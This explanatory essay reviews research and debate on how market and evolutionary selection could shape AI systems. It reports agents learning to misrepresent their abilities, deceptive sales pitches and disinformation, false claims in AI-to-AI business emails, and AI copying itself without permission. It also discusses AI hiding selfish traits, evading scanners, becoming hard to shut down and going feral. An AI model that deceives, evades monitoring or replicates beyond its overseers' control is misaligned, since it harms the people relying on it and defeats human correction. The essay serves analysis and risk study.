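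- **Public good.** Players keep one unit or contribute it. The contributions double, and everyone shares them equally.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives a benefit, but only if at least half of the group contributes.
- **Shared stock.** Players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

Welfare in the table runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
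|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users are collective, one in sixteen groups of four will consist entirely of collective users by chance and will out-earn most other groups. This will practically never happen in a group of 64. Muir's hens became peaceful because whole cages competed, and small groups recreate some of that competition without a breeder.

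The model mattered as much as the instruction. In groups of 64, selfish assistants based on GPT-5.4 Mini ended with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the shared stock game with groups of four, assistants based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ended with 84% of users, split almost evenly between collective and selfish assistants. Gemini's selfish strategies were restrained enough in small groups to keep the stock productive.

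Imitation in this model gives higher earners only a weak advantage, but it acts over many generations. The chance of copying another user is 50% if both have earned the same, and 52.5% if the other has earned more by a tenth of the possible range. That gives a selection advantage (s) of about 5% per generation, enough for a type to go from 1% to 99% of the population in less than a tenth of the simulation's length. Real users rarely know what other people's assistants earn. Willis and colleagues also leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, so they treat their results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

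In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied agents that submit programs and can read each other's code. All of the agents used the model Kimi K2 and received one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, do so without deception, or deceive where it helps. The researchers measured what each type earned against each of the others, then used the replicator equation to calculate how the mix of types would evolve. They did not run the selection process on an actual population of agents.

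In one game, players collect coins on a grid and hurt their opponent by taking coins of the opponent's colour. The plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types in this game. The other game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player scores higher in any single round by betraying, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix, much as either technology could win in Arthur's model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in this game because its best-known strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, take only a few lines of code.

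### Pitches that win customers

Pilgrim and colleagues fixed the payment rule, but in most markets customers decide what gets rewarded. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. The researchers kept the more popular pitch and trained the model on it, so selection acted on messages rather than agents. They used the same method for election messages and social media posts.

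Training made sales pitches more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers. People preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou report that dishonesty also increased, including a 14% rise in deceptive marketing and a 189% rise in disinformation on social media. Both are relative increases from low starting points. Misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's total, but three repeated measurements of the untrained model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this rise could be noise. Disinformation from the other model, Qwen, rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, which is much less likely to be noise. Llama's disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% of posts.

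Misleading pitches and populist messages still increased on average with a second simulated audience, which was described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, but disinformation in election messages did not. So persuasiveness and dishonesty seem to be correlated traits only in some settings, while accuracy and token use moved together in every condition.

Other work suggests that the problem also occurs in larger models and outside training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrite their own instructions between bids. According to a summary by Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. These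 agents learned to deceive individually, but a company that copied the winners would spread the deception further.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI-run businesses as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. More capable models were no more or less likely to send such emails. Businesses sent more of them when they were low on stock or after receiving one, and fewer as time went on.

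### Buyers that take the first offer

Selection favors quality only if buyers compare the offers they receive. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study from October 2025 (Bansal, Hua and colleagues), tested this in a simulated market where AI assistants bought meals and building work from AI-run businesses. The assistants accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time. Responding first gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

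When the search system gave the assistants only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that, with the longer list, assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

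Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, also find that AI shoppers favour whichever of two products comes first. They measured how much more a seller could charge after adding one sentence to a product's description, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. At equal prices, each of six such sentences won at least 95% of choices, but the price premium that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If shoppers favour best-sellers, an early lead in sales helps a product sell more, whatever its quality.

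Nobody went out of business in Microsoft's market, and customers could not replace their assistants. If customers could see that a rival assistant got them better meals, many would switch, and the advantage of answering first would shrink. The experiment therefore measures which sellers would gain at first, but not whether they would keep gaining.

### From twenty agents to deployed systems

In a population of twenty, chance tends to outweigh an advantage of less than about 5% per round. Pilgrim and colleagues could see selection clearly because it was severe. In the token market, an average first-round agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds. A company that runs thousands of agents can detect and act on much smaller differences, so selection on deployed systems could be weaker than in the experiment and still change which agents survive.

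The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether one type will displace the rest in a real market, because its design met most of the conditions for displacement in advance. The agents competed for twenty places, the payment rule never changed, no agent's earnings depended on how common its type was, and nobody rescued a bankrupt agent. Real customers would probably cancel a service that got nine answers in ten wrong. Companies also write and test their prompts deliberately, whereas the experiment relied on blind rewriting.

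Correlated traits are more likely to carry over, because they come from the model, not the market. An agent that stops to ask a person for approval uses more tokens and time than one that doesn't. If a company keeps the agents with the lowest cost per task and doesn't measure the mistakes that asking prevents, it may unintentionally eliminate the agents that ask.

Companies could test this with their own records by tracking which prompts they kept, what each one cost, and how often its output was wrong. They would also need a neutral condition, in which they kept some prompts at random. Otherwise they could mistake the effects of constant rewriting for the effects of selection.

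## The argument that selection will favour AI over people

In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, selection produced agents that got nine answers in ten wrong, although nobody wanted wrong answers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects competition to do much greater damage in a similar way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the AI systems that spread will be those that promote themselves at people's expense, even if some developers build better ones. His argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

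1. AI systems differ, for example in their goals and in how they plan.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate them.
3. Some systems spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between armed forces will largely decide which ones spread, and will weaken safety measures.
5. Selection of this kind tends to favour selfish traits.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

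The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks's main critics accept that AI meets them. Hendrycks illustrates evolution outside biology with web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and the design of its rival Chrome spread when Microsoft used the same underlying technology in a new browser, Edge.

Hendrycks supports the fourth premise with a hypothetical story. A company checks its AI's work carefully at first, then stops after months without a correction. Later it gives the AI broad goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. In the story, companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Hendrycks also points to the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the explicit rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in hours, was more versatile but much harder to understand.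 This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems became more selfish.

The fifth premise rests partly on the argument that an agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option a law-abiding agent has, and more. Suppose breaking a rule saves $10,000 and carries a fine of $100,000. An agent willing to break it profits on average if regulators catch fewer than one violation in ten. With better enforcement, the extra option is worth nothing, so the advantage of weak scruples depends on the law as well as on competition.

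### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that increases a system's own propagation, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intention. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, unknowingly makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. Hendrycks says that an AI that puts a person out of work by taking over a task is often selfish in this sense too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even counts AI as selfish when it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

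The fifth premise is almost a truism under such a broad definition of selfishness, because anything that spreads must have traits that help it spread. Even a spreadsheet would count as selfish if it replaced bookkeepers. The alarming conclusion depends on a narrower kind of selfishness, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown.

Hendrycks does give reasons to expect the narrower kind. He imagines two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in a company's daily operations that removing it would disrupt them. The second will probably last longer, whatever its goals. Selection could plausibly weaken human control in this way, even if the system has no desire to survive.

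The title's claim that selection favours AI "over humans" needs a further argument. Hendrycks treats automation as a sign that AI is fitter than people, and notes that a machine running a million times faster than a brain would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person has. But people, unlike horses, do not disappear when employers stop needing them. AI would threaten human survival only if it also took resources that people need, or control over their use.

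### AI as a domesticated species

The main reply is *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich. It uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolutionary processes can be Darwinian to different degrees. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from very few parents, copying is accurate but not perfect, and change comes in small steps. AI development differs because companies borrow from one another's products, engineers redesign whole systems at once and, above all, people with some foresight choose which variants to try and which to keep.

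Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, three scientists who later joined the debate, draw the opposite lesson from borrowing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance from quite different lineages without waiting for the right mutation, and that an AI system might similarly find and add the code it needs to survive. Borrowing does tangle the family tree, as Boudry and Friederich say, but a useful trait can still spread, probably faster than it would without borrowing.

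Boudry and Friederich's stronger point is that AI is domesticated, because people do the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have long killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. That selection was severe, and it favoured the opposite of selfishness. In the case of AI, people at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing with other models.

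Critics accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild, but only blind selection, in which nobody chooses the winners, tends to produce selfishness. The objection succeeds against any argument that goes straight from the first three premises to the conclusion. Hendrycks can still answer that competition leaves the people doing the choosing little real choice, so his case depends on the fourth premise.

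Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of which ones it copied. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", meaning that they reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing power and money.

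An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the objection is circular. That answers the case of deliberate deception, but selection can also favour misleading behaviour that the AI does not intend. Hendrycks notes that people reward an AI for answers they *think* are right. If they hold a false belief, a model that repeats it scores better than one that corrects it.

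### Can competition make a technology safer?

Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

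Both industries had strict regulators, and a plane crash is hard to hide. Airline passengers also bear the risk themselves, so they have a strong reason to prefer safe airlines, but a company that buys a reckless AI agent may pass the damage on to people who had no part in the purchase. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can also fail in far more ways than a reactor, and that its makers understand much less of its inner workings. On the second point, they reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history. The comparison shows that people can direct selection without understanding the mechanism, but it doesn't show that they can do so safely, because those breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

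### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) about "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. Under those conditions, even very simple replicators evolve cheating and parasitism, as Ray's programs did in Tierra.

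They fear the ecosystem scenario most, but they also think breeding AI is riskier than breeding animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

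Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone does not produce a drive to escape. It is weaker evidence about what a skilled system could do if it acquired such a drive another way, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an agent that writes software and uses the internet can affect the people in charge of it in many ways.

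Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. A lab may select for obedience, but a social media platform can then select for engagement and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central programme, and that a variety of buyers makes it less likely that one type will take over. He is right about traits on which buyers disagree. But nearly all buyers like low prices and apparent competence, so their separate choices favour the same traits.

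They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that which agents leave descendants depends largely on their scores on coding tests that people chose. He is right about selection, but the agents produce the variation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this kind of mixed case, in which people control which systems multiply but not what descendants those systems design.

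### Could AI systems go feral?

Boudry condensed his case into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, in which he accused the three scientists of overstating how close the danger is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in *Reply to Boudry* by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that these abilities did not evolve, but argued that they could make the ecosystem scenario possible.

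*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) adds inheritance to earlier work, reporting that a language model can reproduce itself with heritable variation. The model depends on its surroundings for execution and training, much as a virus depends on its host cell. A lineage that comes to copy itself perfectly stops evolving, so the process may limit itself. These experiments show that the ingredients for natural selection exist, but they don't show a population surviving and competing for many generations without human support.

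Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an agent is evolvable before it goes into use. The checks cover whether it can start new copies of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code persist and it can change them, whether anything rewards some variants more than others, and whether it can reach outside resources such as cloud computers or robots. They would require developers of high-impact systems to record each agent's lineage and would forbid agents to obtain cloud computing on their own. Rana and Singh count market performance among the possible rewards, so an agent in ordinary commercial use could have most of these properties.

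If AI systems did go feral, attempts to remove them could favour the ones that were hardest to remove. Suppose 100,000 copies are running, and 100 of them can evade a scanner that finds 99.9% of the others. One scan leaves about 100 ordinary copies and the 100 evasive ones. It removes 99.8% of the population but raises the evasive copies' share from 0.1% to 50%. If the survivors multiply back to 100,000 and the same scan is repeated, nearly all the remaining copies will be evasive.

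Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, but expects a lasting arms race, not the end of humanity. He notes that defenders have contained computer viruses for decades and that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But most computer viruses don't mutate, which is why he and Friederich had cited them as a marginal case of natural selection. Defenders have therefore had little practice against programs that evolve. The comparison with parasites is also limited, because many parasites die with their hosts, while a feral AI would need people only for as long as it depended on them for electricity and repairs.

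The two sides are closer on policy. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he objects to his opponents' appeal to the precautionary principle, by which they mean planning for the worst outcome experts consider possible. He argues that excessive caution also does harm, and blames opposition to Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop, for tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness from vitamin A deficiency. Such a ban would sacrifice few benefits, so one can support it without accepting the principle. Müller and colleagues' larger demand, for complete central control over AI reproduction, would sacrifice much more and is hard to reconcile with the spread of open-weight models.

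### Do buyers act as breeders?

For AI in ordinary use, the dispute depends on how freely buyers can choose. A dog breeder who rejects a vicious puppy loses only that puppy, but a company that rejects a cheaper AI agent may lose its customers. Suppose a job costs $100 with an agent that asks for approval and $95 with one that doesn't, and competitors using the second agent charge $97. A company that keeps the first agent loses $3 a job if it matches their price. Its managers still choose the agent, but they may go out of business if they keep choosing the more careful one, so they act less like breeders and more like part of the environment in natural selection.

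Who pays for mistakes can change which agent is cheaper to use. If the careless agent causes an average of $8 of damage per job and its user has to pay for it, the agent's total cost is $103, and the careful agent becomes cheaper. If strangers bear the damage, the careless agent remains cheaper for its user. Liability law can therefore give buyers a financial reason to choose safer agents, even if they care only about profit.

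Real competition also tends to leave buyers more freedom than this example does. Inefficient firms often survive for decades, and some OpenRouter customers still choose expensive models. Most companies can probably afford an agent that costs slightly more. The fourth premise is more plausible for armed forces that fear falling behind an enemy, since they may consider caution riskier than a dangerous system.

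Even a breeder with complete control can get a trait that nobody wants. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people favour certain animals without intending to change the breed. In Wilson and colleagues' account, Muir controlled all the breeding of his hens but got violent ones this way, by choosing the best layers. Boudry and Friederich are right that human control removes the general reason to expect selfishness, but a specific reason can remain wherever selfish behaviour improves the score people use to select.

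The token market supports the claim in the title of Ramsey and Tao's *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026), since the market's agents pursued no interests of their own. The harm came from a gap between what the market rewarded and what a buyer would have wanted. Such a gap could harm a society on a large scale even if no AI system tried to preserve itself.

Boudry and his critics agree that people select AI systems for what they can observe. Müller and colleagues call such evaluation "phenotypic", because it is based on behaviour rather than inner workings, and warn that it can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry concedes that this is probably true "and not without risk". He also cites evidence that newer models do better on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and regards this as domestication at work. The better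 scores are encouraging, but selecting models by their scores favours good behaviour only to the extent that the tests detect bad behaviour.

Rare failures are especially hard to select against. If an agent fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. Testers would need about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Until they see one, they can't distinguish the agent from one that never fails, and a careful buyer will choose the failing agent if it is cheaper.

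## Two formal models of selection among AI systems

Hendrycks and his critics argued mostly from analogies with dogs, airlines and parasites. In an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a mathematical model instead. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, so he could not see why Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% without one.

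In a podcast interview quoted in *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, Cowen said that some twenty years of serious discussion of AI and existential risk had not produced a single model. He wanted any such model to reflect that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first. He also wanted it to include people's ability to offer AI systems terms, as they do with employees, and to stop investing in those that shirk.

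Economists have built several formal models of selection among AI systems. In one, by Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes, markets fail to contain machines that copy themselves slightly too much. In another, Andrew Lo, who proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis, and Chaoyi Zhao find that selection can favour machines that help people, though not always enough of these machines.

### Machines that build machines

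Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an economy in which firms run machines on a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine lasts one round of production, and its output can be consumer goods or new machines. The firm chooses how much electricity to use, but the machine's software determines how the output is divided. Software with setting h builds h new machines first, and the rest of the output is consumer goods. The software installs itself on every machine it builds, so new machines inherit the setting.

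An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose there are 100 units of electricity, and H machines together produce 400H/(H + 100) units of output:

| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People are best off with 100 machines. Each then produces two units, one replacement machine and one unit of goods, so the efficient setting is h = 1. If a copying error changes a few machines to h = 1.1, each of those builds 1.1 copies of itself and makes 0.9 units of goods with the same electricity.

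Ely and Szentes call an economy stable if no altered type of machine that starts out very rare can multiply faster than the ordinary type. Ordinary machines replace themselves one for one, so an altered type spreads if its machines each leave more than one descendant per round on average.

### What buyers can see

Suppose first that AI is fully transparent. Buyers know every machine's setting, so each type can have its own price. If machines with h above 1 have a price of zero, a firm that runs one in the example pays 1 for electricity and earns 0.9 from goods and nothing from the copies. The firm does better to leave the machine switched off, so it makes no copies.

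Prices can therefore keep the altered machines from spreading, but Ely and Szentes do not show that they necessarily will. The efficient economy is also compatible with a price of 1 for every machine. An altered machine then earns 0.9 from goods and 1.1 from copies, the same total as an ordinary one, and it spreads. Buyers might pay that price if they expected to resell the copies for as much. To stop the spread, buyers must both recognise the altered machines and refuse to pay for them.

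If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at one price and receive the same electricity. The number of altered machines then grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. Only the economy with 300 machines, in which people get nothing, is stable, because each machine produces just enough to replace itself and no variant can do better.

Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the cases in between. Buyers see a measurement of how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to a in either direction. An ordinary machine can produce any measurement from 1 − a to 1 + a, so buyers treat all machines in that range alike. Suppose they destroy every copy made by a machine that measures above 1 + a. An altered machine still leaves, on average,

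h × (probability that its measurement is no higher than 1 + a)

surviving copies. Ely and Szentes prove that this number exceeds one for some h slightly above 1, however small a is. For small alterations, the risk of detection shrinks faster than the gain from extra copying.

To illustrate, suppose errors of up to 10% are possible and become steadily rarer towards that limit:

| Extra copies | Chance of detection | Growth per round |
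|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | about 0 |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |

Detection removes the machines that copy themselves far too often but misses those that do so slightly too often. Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable economy is again the one that leaves nothing for people.

### How much the catastrophe depends on

When a draft appeared in October 2023, Cowen wrote in the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". The model includes his first ingredient, since firms use the machines that earn them money. He suggested adding rising costs, richer contracts between people and machines, and altered machines that multiply at the expense of other machines instead of people.

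Rising costs would probably change less than Cowen hoped. The amount of electricity is already fixed in the model, so output per machine falls as machines multiply, but this stops their growth only when nothing is left for consumption. Contracts that rewarded machines for the goods they made could matter more.

The most important assumption is that people cannot change the software. A real company could erase a new machine and install a stored copy of the original program. The altered setting would then disappear after one round, because the machines would no longer inherit it. This works only while people control what runs on new hardware.

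The proof also depends on the largest measurement errors being rare. If every error between −10% and +10% were equally likely, a machine with 1% extra copies would exceed the limit 5% of the time. Destroying the copies of any machine that exceeded the limit would then shrink this machine's lineage by about 4% a round.

The theorem also doesn't specify how fast selection would act. In the example with errors of up to 10%, the fastest-growing altered type gains about 0.5% a round, so it needs about 1,900 rounds to grow from a 1% share to 99%. If errors never exceeded 1%, it would need about 184,000 rounds. Even after it spread, machines would make only slightly too many copies, and many more alterations would have to spread before people had nothing left. Better monitoring may therefore delay the catastrophe beyond any useful forecast, even if it doesn't prevent it.

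In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) removes human buyers and asks whether AI agents could police one another. Agents based on a language model grow hops or barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. In the simulations, selfish variants quickly displaced agents that merely shared. Sharing lasted longer when agents refused to trade with selfish partners, but it eventually collapsed. The most durable agents shared and refused to trade with selfish partners only when enough others did the same. But every agent could read its partner's principles before trading, so this method also needs transparency.

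### Helping people as insurance

In Ely and Szentes's economy, a machine that makes goods for people always produces fewer copies of itself and gets nothing in return. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao work out when he would be right.

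The argument in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) depends on risks that all copies share. In a simple case, only the copies that complete a task reproduce in 80% of generations, and only those that follow a rule of conduct reproduce in the other 20%. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, but if every copy in a lineage does so, the lineage dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though an average copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. Ann divided her money between heads and tails in the coin market for the same reason.

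Lo and Zhao apply this to AI lineages whose copies share trained parameters and infrastructure, so that one failure can disable them all. Some copies help people, while the others are self-directed, meaning that they use all their resources to make more copies. After a failure, people restore mainly the copies that helped. The model uses these quantities:

- **f:** the share of a lineage's copies that help people (Lo and Zhao write f with a subscript A).
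- **p:** the probability of a shared failure in each AI generation, which lasts between three months and a year.
- **m:** the number of copies that a self-directed copy leaves in normal times.
- **c:** the fraction of those copies that a helpful copy gives up.
- **s:** people's accuracy, not the selection advantage of earlier sections. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.
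- **h_H and h_A:** how many copies human repair and the lineage's own repair can provide after a failure.

If people offer no other rewards, a lineage's average log growth per generation is

p ln[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) ln[m(1 − cf)]

The first part covers failures and the second covers normal times. As with traders' wealth, selection favours the value of f that makes this average largest.

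The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Failures occur in 20% of generations. In normal times, self-directed copies triple and helpful ones double. After a failure, people restore every helpful copy and no others. A lineage therefore grows by a factor of 3 − f in normal times and f in a failure, and its average log growth is

0.8 ln(3 − f) + 0.2 ln f

A lineage's long-run growth rate is largest when 0.2/f = 0.8/(3 − f), where f is the share of helpful copies. This gives f = 0.6. A self-directed copy leaves 2.4 copies on average and a helpful one only 1.8, but a lineage of only self-directed copies dies out at the first failure. A lineage with 60% helpful copies grows by about 82% a generation, compared with 74% for one in which every copy helps. Selection thus favours a majority of helpful copies, even if none of them has any concern for people.

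This result is sensitive to mistakes about which copies to restore. If people still restore every helpful copy but also wrongly restore half of the self-directed ones, the growth factor in a failure becomes 0.5 + 0.5f. The best value of f then falls to zero, because self-directed copies get enough protection without giving anything up for it.

### Accuracy and autonomy

In Lo and Zhao's model, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

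f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

for s above one half, with negative results counted as zero and results above one counted as one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second subtracts the protection that people give to self-directed copies by mistake, and the third subtracts the lineage's ability to repair itself.

Some help survives only if people's accuracy is above

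s_min = [(1 − p)c(1 + h_A/h_H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

and if the lineage's capacity to repair itself, relative to people's, is below

h_max = (2s − 1)p/[(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

In the illustration, if the lineage cannot repair itself at all, helping persists only if people are more than 70% accurate. If people are perfectly accurate, helping disappears once the lineage's own repair capacity reaches 75% of theirs. Both limits become stricter when failures are rare. With a 2% failure rate and a 10% cost of helping, people must be more than about 86% accurate in the first case, and helping disappears at about 20% of their repair capacity in the second. A more reliable AI needs insurance less, so making AI more reliable can remove its incentive to help.

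Rewards in normal times can replace insurance. If people give the copies they favour extra resources worth a fraction B of normal output, selection favours every copy helping when (2s − 1)B is at least c. In the illustration, at 90% accuracy, the extra resources would have to be worth about 42% of normal output. Such rewards are close to the contracts Cowen had in mind, and to ordinary business, where customers pay for useful work. The insurance argument therefore matters mainly for help that nobody pays for in full.

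A lineage can also stop needing people by putting output into its own backups. In the illustration, with perfectly accurate people, helping uses a third of a copy's output and yields one unit of repair. Once private backups yield more than three units of repair per unit of output, they outperform helping, and the favoured share of helpful copies drops from 60% to zero. The lineage still uses a fifth of its output for insurance, but only the lineage benefits.

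Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose the lineage can save a tenth of its copies by itself (h_A = 0.1) and human repair initially provides one copy for each helpful copy after a failure. The favoured share starts at 52%. If people's total repair capacity is fixed, each copy gets less of it as the AI population grows. Once the population reaches 7.5 times its initial size, selection favours no help at all. The AI population keeps growing because this lineage can now expand without people.

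### Who will do the checking?

Lo and Zhao also ask whether people would keep directing their help accurately. Checking what AI systems have done takes effort, while everyone may benefit from the helpful behaviour it encourages. Checking is then a public good. People who leave it to others do better than those who check, so the checkers die out in the model.

If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive and spread, but only if enough people already check. If checkers are perfectly accurate and everyone else restores copies at random, at least 40% of people in the illustration must check before selection favours any help. Below that level, checkers lose out by checking and get nothing in return.

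This part of the model is less convincing as a forecast because it treats checking as a trait that people inherit. In practice, a government can tax everyone and hire inspectors, which is how societies pay for many public goods. Lo and Zhao acknowledge leaving out such institutions. But voters and companies may still underfund checking, since they too would prefer someone else to pay.

### Enough help to last but too little to live on

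Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink. Both effects become stronger as AI becomes more common relative to people. If there is no limit to this influence, people need a helpful share of at least

f_req = (harm from self-directed activity) / (harm from self-directed activity + benefit from helpful activity)

This example uses the lineage with a favoured share of 52% and assumes that human repair per copy stays constant. If a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of helpful activity does good, people need a share of at least 50% to survive, so they survive. If it does 1.5 times as much harm, they need at least 60%, and the human population declines towards zero even though selection still favours a majority of helpful copies.

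This result holds only if the AI population can outgrow people without their help. If AI cannot repair itself at all and people's capacity to repair it depends on their numbers, AI cannot recover from its failures as the human population declines. The AI population then shrinks too, so it does less harm and people can recover. In this version, AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction, even though selection favours AI that helps them too little to keep their numbers growing.

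Chance can decide the outcome when AI is partly independent. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, in which human repair capacity rose and fell with the population. In 52% of them, the helpful share passed the required level within ten human generations. In one such run, five early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to grow. In a run with only one early failure, AI grew faster and the human population declined.

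Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of assumptions in which AI could not repair itself. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them. The figure rose to 36.4% when people gave rewards worth 20% of normal output, and to 99.7% when failures were more frequent, people were more accurate, helping was less burdensome and the required share was lower. The model shows what human survival would depend on, but these percentages are not probabilities of survival, because the ranges are guesses and nobody has a record of such failures from which to estimate p.

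### Penalties and pretence

People can also select AI systems directly, as breeders do, by limiting the copying of those they judge to be self-directed. Stronger penalties do not always produce more help. In Lo and Zhao's example, a system loses 10% of its copies by helping, 15% by faking help, and 20% by escaping human control, and evaluators misjudge one in ten honest systems and one in ten openly self-directed ones. Genuine help wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of a system's copies. Below that range, openly self-directed systems do better. Above it, honest systems lose so many copies to mistaken penalties that systems that fake help do better.

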